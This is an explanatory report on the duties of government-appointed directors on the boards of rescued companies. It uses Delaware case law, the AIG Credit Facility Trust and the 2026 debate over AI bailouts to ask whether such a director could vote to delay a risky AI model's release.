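# Government-appointed directors on the boards of rescued companies, and whether they can put safety before shareholders

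## How a rescue gives the state a say over a company's board

A government-appointed director is a member of a company's board whom a public body, or trustees acting for one, nominated, elected or appointed. In the United States, such directors have mostly joined boards as a result of a rescue. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the federal government put money into the insurer American International Group (AIG), the carmaker General Motors, hundreds of banks, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These investments gave it varying degrees of power over who sat on the companies' boards.

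Directors usually owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, regardless of who appointed them, so it is unclear how far a government-appointed director may pursue a public goal that costs shareholders money. The problem is old in banking and manufacturing. It now also affects companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), because their products may endanger people who are not shareholders, and because by late 2026 American legislators were openly arguing about whether to bail such companies out.

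### Who runs a company, and for whom

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. Under *§ 141. Board of directors* of the Delaware Code, which governs most large American companies, a board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets strategy and approves the largest decisions. Each director has access to the company's information and can speak at board meetings, but the board acts by majority and a single director has only one vote.

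Common shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share and from a list of candidates the sitting board proposes. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove a director at any time without giving a reason. Some companies make this harder by dividing the board into classes whose terms end in different years. Shareholders can then remove a director mid-term only for cause, the rule at issue in the Delaware case *Roven v. Cotter*. A state that bought most of the votes in a company with three such classes might have to wait for two annual meetings before its candidates held most of the seats.

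The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state. The Delaware Code requires it to state the company's purpose, though "any lawful act or activity" is enough. A charter can also create shares with unequal votes, reserve board seats for a particular holder, or give some of the board's powers to someone else. Changing it ordinarily takes the approval of both the board and the shareholders. A rescuer who wants lasting influence has good reason to write it into the charter while the company still needs the money.

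Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, an official introduction to the state's company law, they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and think before they decide. The duty of loyalty forbids them to serve their own interest, or a third party's, at the expense of the corporation and its stockholders. A government can be such a third party, even if it put the director on the board. Courts still leave most board decisions alone. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that an informed, disinterested decision made in good faith should stand, even if it turns out badly.

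Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider workers, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so also benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a different task. The company is for-profit, but under the Delaware Code's *§ 362. Public benefit corporation defined* (2024), its founders or shareholders must also intend it to produce a public benefit identified in its charter. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and that public benefit. Directors can therefore give weight to outsiders for their own sake, without having to show that shareholders will profit. However, outsiders gain no right to sue if the board gives them little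 weight.

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, but its Court of Chancery first ruled on their directors' duties only on July 29, 2026 (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*). The case concerned a sale of control, and the court held that the directors did not have the usual duty to seek the best price for stockholders. There is still very little law on how judges would treat a board that gave up revenue for safety.

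### Forms of rescue and routes to the board

A state can gain a say over a company's board in three ways. It can vote as a shareholder, it can hold a contractual right to appoint or nominate directors, or a statute can transfer the board's powers to a public agency. Which of these is available depends largely on the form of the rescue.

A loan by itself gives the state no say over a company's board. A lender has a claim to repayment ahead of every shareholder, but it has no vote. It can, however, refuse to lend unless the company accepts new directors or issues shares alongside the debt. As a condition of the Federal Reserve's 2008 loan, AIG had to issue preferred stock that carried most of the votes. A guarantee, under which the state promises to pay a company's creditors if the company cannot, likewise exposes the state to losses without by itself giving it shares to vote. Representative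 Casar's draft House resolution against AI bailouts (2026) lists such guarantees among its 2008 precedents, including those for money market funds and bank debts.

Preferred stock pays its holders a dividend before common shareholders receive anything. Its holders ordinarily cannot vote for directors, but the stock's terms often let them elect one or two once the company has missed a set number of dividends. The Treasury held this kind of right at hundreds of banks after 2008.

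Common stock carries votes in proportion to the holding. A state with more than half the votes can in principle choose the entire board, as the United States could at General Motors in 2009. If it has only 5%, it can do little more than support or oppose candidates put forward by others, unless it has also negotiated a seat. An owner with enough votes or influence to direct the company is a controlling shareholder, and so owes limited legal duties to the other shareholders.

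In a conservatorship, by contrast, a public agency takes over the powers of a failing company's shareholders, directors and officers, and runs the company itself or through people it selects. The shareholders keep their shares. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac entered conservatorship in September 2008, under a statute Congress had passed that summer. The American laws that allow this cover banks and other financial institutions. A technology company that runs out of money instead goes to bankruptcy court, where it either reorganises its debts and carries on (Chapter 11) or sells its assets to pay creditors (Chapter 7).

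Whether the state elects a director with its votes or uses a right to appoint one, that director has the same duties as any other. Only a statute, or a charter with unusual terms, changes what those duties are and who they are owed to.

### Safety priorities and the release decision

In this report, a safety priority is a precaution that largely benefits people outside the company. The standard example is delaying the release of an AI model. Suppose a developer has finished a model, but its tests have raised a serious, unresolved doubt about misuse. The board must choose between releasing the model now and waiting three months for further work. We call this choice the release decision.

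Suppose, for illustration, that the delay costs the company $1 billion in lost sales. It also reduces the expected harm from the model. That reduction is worth $200 million to the company, through fewer lawsuits and less damage to its reputation, and $3 billion to everyone else. Society as a whole gains a net $2.2 billion, but the company loses a net $800 million. In general, if the delay costs the company *c*, saves it *s* and benefits outsiders by *p*, the interests of the company and society conflict whenever *c* is greater than *s* but smaller than *s* + *p*. If *s* exceeds *c*, the delay leaves the company better off too, and any director can comfortably vote for it.

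Liability law narrows the gap between the interests of shareholders and outsiders by making the company pay for some of the harm it does to others. It cannot close the gap entirely, because a company can lose no more than it has. Outsiders therefore bear most of the harm from the worst accidents, whatever a court awards. The problem is likely to be worse in a rescued company, whose shareholders have little left to lose and may rationally prefer a gamble.

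The conflict remains when the state owns part of the company. If the government holds 60% of the shares, taxpayers bear $480 million of the company's loss, but they still come out ahead because the gain in safety is worth $3 billion. The private owners of the other 40% are the people most likely to sue. They lose $320 million and benefit from the added safety only as members of the public.

This report asks whether a government-appointed director may lawfully vote for a precaution, such as delaying a launch, that the director believes will lower the company's value, and whether that vote would change what the company does. The legal question is hard only when the director cannot honestly give a business reason for the delay. Such reasons are often available, since a scandal or a lawsuit can cost more than a late launch. On a board of nine, one appointee who favours waiting needs four colleagues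 to agree. The outcome also depends on whether the state wants the precaution at all. A government that hopes to sell its shares at a profit, or to beat a foreign rival, may choose directors who would rather launch without waiting.

### The bailout debate in AI

As of early December 2026 no government had rescued a leading AI developer, but the possibility had been a political subject for about a year. On November 5, 2025 a senior OpenAI executive suggested that the government might help to finance the company's data centres. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, by the campaign group The People United, says that OpenAI's finance chief called for a federal "backstop" for its data centre debt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disowned the idea the next day. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025), he wrote that the company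 did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. His statement shows what OpenAI wanted when investors were still eager to lend, but it does not bind the company and would not bind a government that feared the effects of a collapse.

Those effects could be large. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts spending on AI infrastructure by major American technology companies at about $420 billion in 2025, and projected AI-related investment in the United States at close to $600 billion for 2026. Eight companies with substantial AI business made up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 share index. Much of the building relies on borrowed money. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Senator Schiff (2026) pointed to banks,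 insurers and pension funds that hold the debt through structures that obscure who bears the risk.

AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Part of the trouble began at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 amid a personal scandal with national security implications. By Schiff's account, the sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days. Schiff concluded that Congress should rule out a taxpayer rescue now, before companies and lenders come to count on one.

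On October 28 Casar and Representative Maxine Waters unveiled their resolution, which would put the House on record against emergency lending, capital infusions and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies, and in favour of ordinary bankruptcy. Luckey (2026) points out in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that the measure is nonbinding and would leave existing rescue powers intact. Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won the House. The Revolving Door Project, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), urged Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstances. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, advised policymakers to prepare for the industry's demands before a crash. If these campaigners prevail, creditors and a bankruptcy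 judge will decide a failed developer's future, and there will be no rescue through which the government could appoint directors.

AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* treats tax credits, direct investments and a $1 billion federal loan for a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft as a bailout already under way. That stretches the word, since most of this support goes to companies in no danger of collapse, but it does show that public money can enter an industry without a crisis. The government could also acquire shares without one. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, described a discussion of such a stake in July 2026.

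The nearest thing to a rescue so far involved no money or shares. Nvidia's board had refused to take Jensen Huang back as CEO, but reversed itself on November 23 after President Trump called for his reinstatement. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said in an interview quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher, though still 31% below their October record. Common Dreams' *'Too Big to Fail'?* (2026) presented the episode as the industry's first government bailout, while governance experts in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* thought it had damaged the board's credibility.

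Huamani and Madhani mention no public investment in Nvidia and no government seat on its board, so the president's influence doesn't seem to have come through any of the three routes. He also pushed in a direction that pleased investors, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen if a government asked a board to give up revenue for safety. The directors justified the decision in the customary terms, as "in the best interests of our stockholders, employees, partners and customers".

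## What a government-appointed director owes under ordinary company law

Nvidia's directors had a legal reason to put stockholders first on that list. A director picked by the White House would have needed the same justification. The law professors Kahan and Rock (2010) wrote *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* about the stakes the US government had just acquired in carmakers and banks. The paper explains that directors owe no extra duty to the group that elected them.

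### One duty for every director

The leading case, *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc* (1983), involved a private parent company. The conglomerate Signal bought 50.5% of the industrial company UOP in 1975 and elected six of its thirteen directors. Three years later Signal considered buying the rest. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, studied the purchase for Signal and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal paid $21, a difference of about $17 million in total, and UOP's outside directors never saw the study. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with the other shareholders, and Justice Moore wrote that there is "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware."

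Arledge and Chitiea went wrong by working for their sponsor without telling their own board. An appointee who is open about the sponsor's aims is in a better position. Kahan and Rock also note that the court qualified its strong language by stressing that nobody had set up independent negotiations and that Signal's designees had not withdrawn completely from the decision. Boards have since used independent committees and abstention to protect directors with conflicts.

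The *Trados* decision of 2013 is closer to the situation of a rescuer who holds preferred stock. Venture capital funds owned preferred shares in Trados, a translation software company, and had designees on its board. The board sold the company for $60 million. Preferred holders received $52.2 million, managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan, and common shareholders got nothing. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that directors must try to maximise value for the common shareholders, who own what is left after the company has met its contracts. The special rights of preferred stock are contract rights, and the board need only honour them. Pepper Hamilton (2013), a law firm, warned that designees of preferred investors could face personal liability if they ignored this. The Trados directors were not held liable because the court found that the common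 stock had been worthless before the sale, so paying nothing for it was fair. A Treasury appointee who pushed for a quick sale to recover the government's preferred investment would risk the same claim.

Kovvali and Macey (2025), in *Private Profits and Public Business*, trace directors' duty to common shareholders partly to the idea that shareholders hold the residual claim. They gain when a product succeeds and are the first to lose when an investment fails. A rescue weakens that reasoning, since taxpayers have taken on losses that would otherwise have fallen on investors, but it does not by itself change the directors' duty.

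None of this requires an appointee to keep quiet about what the government wants. E. Norman Veasey, a former chief justice of Delaware, and Christine Di Guglielmo wrote in 2008 about "constituency directors", whom a particular investor or group puts on a board. Kahan and Rock quote their argument that such directors could advocate their sponsor's interests if shareholders and fellow directors knew whom they represented. They could try to persuade the board that those interests matched the company's. Kahan and Rock add that nobody can fault a Treasury nominee for truthfully reporting the Treasury's views, because a board ought to know them. So an appointee may tell colleagues that the government wants them to wait in the release decision, and explain why, but the vote itself is more difficult.

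In practice, courts rarely punish directors who lean towards the sponsors who appointed them. According to New England Biz Law Update (2017), the legal system has to compromise because companies need investors and investors want directors who will look after their money. Gelter and Helleringer, in *Lift Not the Painted Veil! To Whom Are Directors' Duties Really Owed?*, think it is close to hypocritical to let a group choose directors and then forbid those directors to press its interests. They also think the legal definition of a director's goal matters less than it seems, because enforcement is so limited. But the courts' tolerance developed around investors who, like most of their fellow shareholders, wanted a higher return. A government that wants a company to give up revenue for safety can't assume that judges will be as lenient.

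British law reaches a similar position by statute. According to DLA Piper's *Global Guide to Directors' Duties*, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to do what they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole, while having regard to employees, the community and the environment. Directors must consider each of these factors but need not give any of them a particular weight, according to *Directors' Duties* (2025), a guide to the statutory regime. The Act also requires directors to exercise independent judgment. A nominee may listen to the minister who appointed them but may not simply take instructions, unless the company's constitution or an agreement the company has properly made allows it.

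### Three objections to government directors

Charles Elson, a professor of corporate governance at the University of Delaware, thinks governments should stay off boards. Elson and Goossen (2016), in *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom*, say that the appointee has conflicting obligations, the other directors cannot do their jobs normally, and investors lose trust in the board.

They argue that a government invests for political ends, such as saving jobs, and expects its director to support those ends, while the law demands decisions that protect shareholder value. They call this "an impossible position to occupy". That fairly describes a direct clash, but many decisions do not involve one. On a panel that Elson moderated in 2015, Mary Schapiro, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found the idea of government representatives on boards very problematic.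 Yet she saw many shared concerns between regulators and the boards of financial companies, since both want the institution to be sound. An appointee can also state the government's view and then abstain, which protects the director but removes the vote that the government wanted on the board.

Elson and Goossen worry that the other directors will give way because they fear the state will regulate against them or have them replaced. There is good evidence for this fear, but it doesn't depend on the state having a board seat. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel without gaining a seat. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The directors received a summary in which the lawyer accepted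 that they could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

A government that can do this by telephone has little need of a director. An appointee who states the government's position to the whole board, with minutes being taken, may make the pressure easier to see and resist. If the government wants safety to take priority, the habit of deference that Elson and Goossen deplore could help its one appointee win the five votes needed for a majority on a board of nine.

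Investor mistrust is the hardest of the three to assess. Elson and Goossen give the example of Volkswagen, where the German state of Lower Saxony held about 20% of the company and two board seats. They report an argument that this arrangement contributed to the culture behind the emissions scandal, but a single company cannot show how much of that culture came from the state's stake. In *The U.S. Government as Control Shareholder of the Financial and Automotive Sector*, Verret says that academic findings on privatised companies in which governments kept shares are mixed. One leading study he cites found that industries in which governments kept a stake were twice as likely to need and get a bailout, but this may be because governments keep shares in the industries they would never allow to fail.

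Semafor's *Intel sovereign wealth stake is bad news for shareholders* raised a different worry, that the government's promise to vote its Intel shares with the board in almost all cases could embolden directors to defy other shareholders. That problem would exist even if the government had no public goal. If the board put safety first, investors' mistrust would be partly justified. They would expect the board to give up some profit and would pay less for the shares.

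### The release decision in numbers

The profit the board would give up depends on the risk. Suppose delaying the model would cost the company $1 billion and cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 0.5%. An accident would wipe out the company's $20 billion of equity and do $500 billion of uncompensated harm to outsiders. Because the delay reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points, its expected benefit is $300 million to shareholders and $7.5 billion to outsiders.

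| | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | $1bn | $0.3bn | −$0.7bn |
| The state, holding 60% of the shares | $0.6bn | $0.18bn | −$0.42bn |
| Private holders of the other 40% | $0.4bn | $0.12bn | −$0.28bn |
| Outsiders | none | $7.5bn | +$7.5bn |

Society gains $6.8 billion. A state that cares about its citizens' safety should accept its own $0.42 billion investment loss, at least if enough of those outsiders live within its borders. If 95% of the harm would fall on other countries, the state's own residents gain only $0.375 billion, which is less than the state would lose, so a government that counted only them might prefer to launch.

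Shareholders break even only if the delay cuts the chance of an accident by five percentage points, because 5% of $20 billion is $1 billion, while society breaks even at a cut of about 0.19 points.

Much of the gap comes from the company's financial weakness. If its equity were worth $200 billion, an accident still wiped it out, and the delay still cost $1 billion, waiting would save shareholders an expected $3 billion, and an ordinary board would wait unprompted. Waiting breaks even at about $67 billion of equity, and a developer that needed rescuing probably has less than that.

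### Where the law leaves room to wait

The board's choice is different if the law requires the precaution. Suppose a statute forbids releasing a model while a serious test failure is unresolved, and the fine for breaking it is $100 million. The board must wait, even though paying the fine would be much cheaper. Delaware courts treat a deliberate choice to break the law as a failure of good faith, even when it is profitable. A government that wants a precaution can therefore secure it most reliably by requiring it of every developer by law, which it can do without appointing a director.

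An official's wish has no such force. Giovanni Prezioso, a former general counsel of the SEC, spoke on Elson's panel about Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch during the 2008 crisis. He said no regulator was going to tell the bank's directors that the deal was the right fiduciary decision and take responsibility for it. He wanted governments to say clearly what they expect companies to do.

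Even when the law does not require a delay, directors can choose one if they believe it protects the company's long-run value. Nobody can measure a 2% chance of an unprecedented accident. One director may honestly think that the delay cuts the risk by six points rather than one and a half, or that a reputation for care will win business customers. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not replace the directors' estimate with its own. An appointee who is also a serving official may not count as disinterested, but Kahan and Rock note that the rule still protects a decision if conflicted directors are not a majority of those who approved it.

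The directors must actually be acting for the reasons they give. The Delaware Supreme Court has held that a director who intentionally acts for a purpose other than the company's best interests fails to act in good faith. Minutes showing that the directors accepted the figures in the table and then waited for the public's sake would be damaging evidence.

A rescued company has a business reason to do what the government wants that other companies mostly lack, because it needs the government's goodwill. Kahan and Rock test this with an invented example in which the Treasury controls both a carmaker and a finance company, and presses the finance company to make cheap loans to the carmaker's customers and dealers. Two of the finance company's seven directors are Treasury nominees. They report the Treasury's views, and the board unanimously approves the loans. If the directors knew the loans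 were bad for the company and gave in to pressure, they arguably lacked good faith. They would answer that a fragile company, open to regulation and perhaps in need of another bailout, does better by keeping the government happy.

In the release decision, that argument holds in theory whenever the government's goodwill is worth more than $0.7 billion to the company. It is also uncomfortable, because the board may obey more freely when the government could treat the company worse. Kahan and Rock regard the law as unresolved. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to give weight to directors' approval of a merger after a private controlling shareholder had threatened a hostile offer at a lower price. It did not decide whether those directors had acted in bad faith.

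Collins Seitz, a Delaware Supreme Court justice who had represented AIG's board as a lawyer, was more accommodating of the government on Elson's panel. He said that when a company is on the edge of collapse, the directors' duty is to do what the government wants so that the company can recover. Even afterwards, he said, fighting the regulator in a highly regulated industry will not help shareholders in the long run. These were conference remarks and would not bind him in deciding a case.

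An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, brought such a case in March 2026 against the company's directors, the commerce secretary and the Commerce Department. According to the D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026), he claims that the directors gave the government $11 billion of stock for no meaningful return, in response to extortionate threats. In exchange, the government released about $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel. Stan reports that the company's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the money. A hearing is due on December 10, 2026. Intel was not facing insolvency, so its directors cannot argue that the company's survival was at stake as easily as the board of a rescued developer could. If the court accepts their defence anyway, directors who delay a model at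 the government's request will have a useful precedent, but the judge may well decide the case on narrower grounds.

Directors also have a duty to monitor legal compliance and safety risks. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and ran short of cash. According to the complaint, its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for staying informed about food safety, although this was essential to its business. The court allowed the suit to go ahead.

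The Court of Chancery did the same in the *Boeing* case in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had ignored the warning in the first crash. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing because the suit concerned harm to the company. The families of the dead had to bring their own claims.

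These cases support many useful demands by a government-appointed director. The director can insist that test results reach the board before each release, that a committee take responsibility for safety, and that managers answer an unresolved warning in writing. Making such demands is part of a director's job, whoever made the appointment. However, the duty requires the board only to keep itself informed and respond to warnings, not to reach a particular decision. Directors who study the 2% estimate, discuss it seriously and then launch have probably met the duty. Courts have also been reluctant to extend it from breaches of law to ordinary business risks, so its reach in AI depends on how much safety law applies to the models.

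Insolvency gives directors more reason to be cautious. In *Gheewalla* (2007), a creditor sued three Goldman Sachs employees whom the bank had placed on the board of Clearwire, a struggling wireless company. The Delaware Supreme Court held that creditors of an insolvent company may sue on its behalf, because they then gain or lose as its value changes. They may not bring their own claims against directors for breach of fiduciary duty. While a company is still solvent, even barely, its directors continue to serve the shareholders.

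Suppose the developer is insolvent and an accident would destroy $70 billion of assets and business value, nearly all of it owed to lenders. The delay now saves an expected $1.05 billion and costs $1 billion. A director can vote for it as a way to preserve the company's value. If the government is one of the lenders, the delay also serves its financial interest. The interests of the people an accident would hurt still don't count, because those people become creditors only after it happens.

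### The conflict that remains

None of these justifications applies if the developer is solvent, no law requires the delay, the board has studied the risk, and the government is neither threatening the company nor rewarding it. Under ordinary company law, a government-appointed director who accepts the figures in the table may then argue for waiting, abstain or resign, but may not vote for a delay that costs shareholders $0.7 billion in order to spare outsiders $7.5 billion.

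A director might be able to justify the delay by counting shareholders' other investments. Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies. If a tenth of the harm from an accident fell on other businesses that the developer's shareholders own, the delay would save those businesses an expected $0.75 billion. That is slightly more than the $0.7 billion the developer would lose, so its shareholders as a group would gain.

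James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, made this kind of argument in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). He claimed that Meta's directors had pursued the company's profits in ways that damaged the wider economy and therefore the portfolios of its diversified shareholders. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the suit. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, regardless of what else they own. McRitchie wanted to compel directors to consider portfolios, so the court did not have to judge a board that had done so voluntarily. But the same definition of duty would also be an obstacle for a board that gave up company value for the sake of other companies, or one that relied on the state's interest as a government, which has even less to do with the value of the company's shares.

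The difficulty remains even though the state owns 60% and would like to wait. Delaware directors must use their own judgment and need not follow the wishes of a majority. The private holders of the other 40% are also entitled to a board that considers their interests. If the state bought them out, the difficulty would largely disappear, because the board would no longer be spending their money on the state's goal.

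The state could also pay the company $0.8 billion to wait three months. Every director could then vote for the delay in good conscience, because shareholders would be $0.1 billion better off. The state would recover 60% of the payment through the value of its shares. The payment is small compared with the public benefit of $7.5 billion, but it might encourage developers to threaten to release dangerous models. A charter clause can avoid the problem by redirecting the directors' duty from the start, as OpenAI's does.

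### The state's own duties as controlling shareholder

Controlling shareholders also have duties. Under the traditional Delaware rules that Kahan and Rock describe, a controlling shareholder that makes the company deal with it on terms that favour the shareholder must show that both the price and the process were fair. Courts call this standard "entire fairness", and it is far more demanding than the business judgment rule.

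Verret (2009), in *Treasury Inc*, argued that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve generally controlled the companies they had rescued, even with relatively small stakes. Amendments to Delaware law in March 2025 make that much harder to argue. A shareholder with less than half the votes, and no right to elect a majority of the board, is now a controller only if it has at least a third of the votes and managerial power that amounts to control. The US government's 10% stake in Intel is well below the one-third threshold.

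At 60% the state is plainly a controller, but it isn't clear that it must answer for the release decision. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a parent company made its subsidiary pay very large dividends. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to the dividends because the minority received its proportionate share. But the court required the parent to prove fairness when it let its own affiliates break a contract with the subsidiary, because the parent had gained something the minority had not.

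If the company delays something for safety, every shareholder loses in proportion to their stake, and the added safety is available to everyone. But the state also achieves a policy goal and perhaps gains some votes. The 2025 amendments cover acts that give the controller "a financial or other benefit" that stockholders generally do not share, and a private investor would surely argue that political credit is such a benefit.

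The state can use the same amendments to protect the decision. Except in transactions that take a company private, a controller no longer has to prove that an act was fair if a properly empowered committee of disinterested directors approves it in good faith, or if most of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders favour it. Before 2025, either step usually only shifted the burden of proof. Under the statute, a director is not conflicted merely because an interested party nominated or voted for them. A government-appointed director with no other ties to the government could therefore sit on the committee.

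Another advantage of putting a safety priority to a shareholder vote is that investors are free to consider their wider portfolios when they vote, even though directors are not allowed to assume that investors care about those portfolios. In the example above, diversified private shareholders might well approve a delay that their board could not have chosen itself.

### Who could sue

A private shareholder who objected to the delay would normally have to sue on the company's behalf, because the company lost the money. The shareholder must first ask the board to bring the case, unless at least half the directors would be unable to judge the request impartially. One or two government appointees on a board of nine would be too few to meet that test. Any damages would go to the company, so a state that owned 60% of the shares would get 60% of the benefit. A court could instead order the board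 to change course, but a three-month delay would probably be over before a trial began.

The directors face little risk of personal liability unless they acted disloyally. Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for careless decisions, and Kahan and Rock assume that a large company has such a clause. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so an appointee who voted to wait after admitting that shareholders would lose might be liable. But Kahan and Rock note that an appointee whose vote did not change the result did not cause the loss.

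Chief executives face more legal risk than directors. Kahan and Rock imagine one who agrees to a government request over the telephone without asking the board. A shareholder could argue that the executive agreed in order to protect their own job. Since 2022 a company's charter can shield senior officers too, but not from suits brought on the company's behalf. An executive who receives such a call about a model has good reason to take the request to the board.

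Suing the government itself is harder. The federal government is immune from suit except where it has consented, and Kahan and Rock examine three statutes that give consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act covers civil wrongs, but a breach of loyalty may not count as one, and the Act exempts discretionary decisions. The Tucker Act covers claims for money based on the Constitution, federal law or a contract, but creates no rights of its own. The Administrative Procedure Act allows court orders against agencies but not damages. In a longer article under the same title, Kahan and Rock (2011) concluded that federal provisions had "largely displaced, but hardly replaced" Delaware's limits on controlling shareholders. Morris (2014), in *When a Bailout Is a Taking*, adds that courts are unlikely to apply state fiduciary law to a federal agency carrying out a rescue. One federal court had already declined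 to do so in the AIG litigation. Morris also found that a claim by shareholders that the government had taken their property without compensation would succeed only under narrow conditions.

Kahan and Rock also predicted that such suits would end up in federal court, because federal law allows the government to move a case against it out of state court. They advised Delaware's judges to welcome this, since Congress could take over company law if the state obstructed a national rescue. Paisner filed his case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, and it moved to the federal district court on April 10, according to Justia's public docket for *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). On May 21, the government and Intel's directors asked for its dismissal.

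The people with the most at stake in the release decision could not bring any of these claims. Someone who fears an accident cannot sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty for launching too early, and a victim would have to sue the company for the harm.

So the state can press for a precaution at little legal risk, while the director it appointed remains bound to the shareholders. Verret wanted to end that immunity. He proposed that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve hold their shares through trusts with an explicit duty to maximise long-term shareholder wealth, and that other investors should be able to sue under state law. This would have protected those investors from officials who wanted to keep a redundant factory open, but it would also have stopped the government from using its shares to ask for a safer launch.

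## Trustees between the state and the company: the AIG Credit Facility Trust

The US government already held its shares in AIG through a trust, though on terms that Verret criticised. From March 2009 until January 2011, the AIG Credit Facility Trust controlled most of the votes in the insurer, and its three trustees, all private citizens, decided how to cast them. The trustees held the shares for the Treasury and owed it their loyalty, while the directors they elected owed theirs to AIG and its shareholders.

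### Why the New York Fed used a trust

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors approved an emergency loan of $85 billion to AIG from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), one of the US central bank's twelve regional banks. In return the government was to receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price and carry no votes until they are exercised. Within a week the New York Fed had replaced the warrants with preferred stock that could vote at once. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler (2015) put the cost of exercising the warrants at about $30 billion. The government paid $500,000 for the preferred stock by forgiving that much of the loan.

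Officials doubted that either the New York Fed or the Treasury had the legal power to own voting stock. Wheeler found that Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, came up with the idea of using a trust to get around this. The bank's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* mentions both "legal impediments" and conflicts of interest. The bank supervised other financial companies and helped carry out monetary policy, and it did not want to control the world's largest insurer at the same time.

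Both reasons are believable, but the legal one had weakened by the time the trustees signed the agreement on January 16, 2009. In October 2008, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which allowed the Treasury to buy shares in troubled companies. By the signing, the Treasury already directly owned $40 billion of a different AIG preferred stock.

Sources give two figures for the government's stake in AIG. The September loan promised the government 79.9%. In November the Treasury bought $40 billion of preferred shares and received warrants for about 2% of the common stock with them, so the trust's portion was cut to 77.9% to keep the total the same. Judges describing the original deal use 79.9%, while the New York Fed and the trustees use 77.9%.

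### The trustees and their instructions

The New York Fed chose the trustees in consultation with the Treasury. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Statement Regarding Establishment of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (2009) named Jill Considine, former chairman of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which processes American securities trades; Chester Feldberg, former chairman of Barclays Americas; and Douglas Foshee, chief executive of the energy company El Paso. All three had ties to the Federal Reserve. Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years, Considine had served on its board, and Foshee chaired the board of the Dallas Fed's Houston branch. When Foshee resigned in February 2010, the fund manager Peter Langerman replaced him on the Treasury's recommendation, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Statement Regarding Appointment of New Trustee to AIG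 Credit Facility Trust* (2010).

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) set out the trustees' instructions. Section 1.01 made the Treasury the sole beneficiary. "Treasury" meant the public purse, so any proceeds went into the government's general fund. The agreement referred separately to the "Treasury Department", the ministry, which had a right to be consulted but was not the beneficiary. A trustee would therefore have struggled to argue that the beneficiary's interests included everything a government cares about, such as public safety.

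Section 2.04 gave the trustees the exclusive right to vote the stock, including the right to elect and remove directors. If they could not agree, they decided by majority. They had to support several charter amendments that the rescue terms called for, but otherwise had full discretion. They could not become AIG directors themselves or manage the company. They also could not elect anyone who had been an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury Department in the year before nomination.

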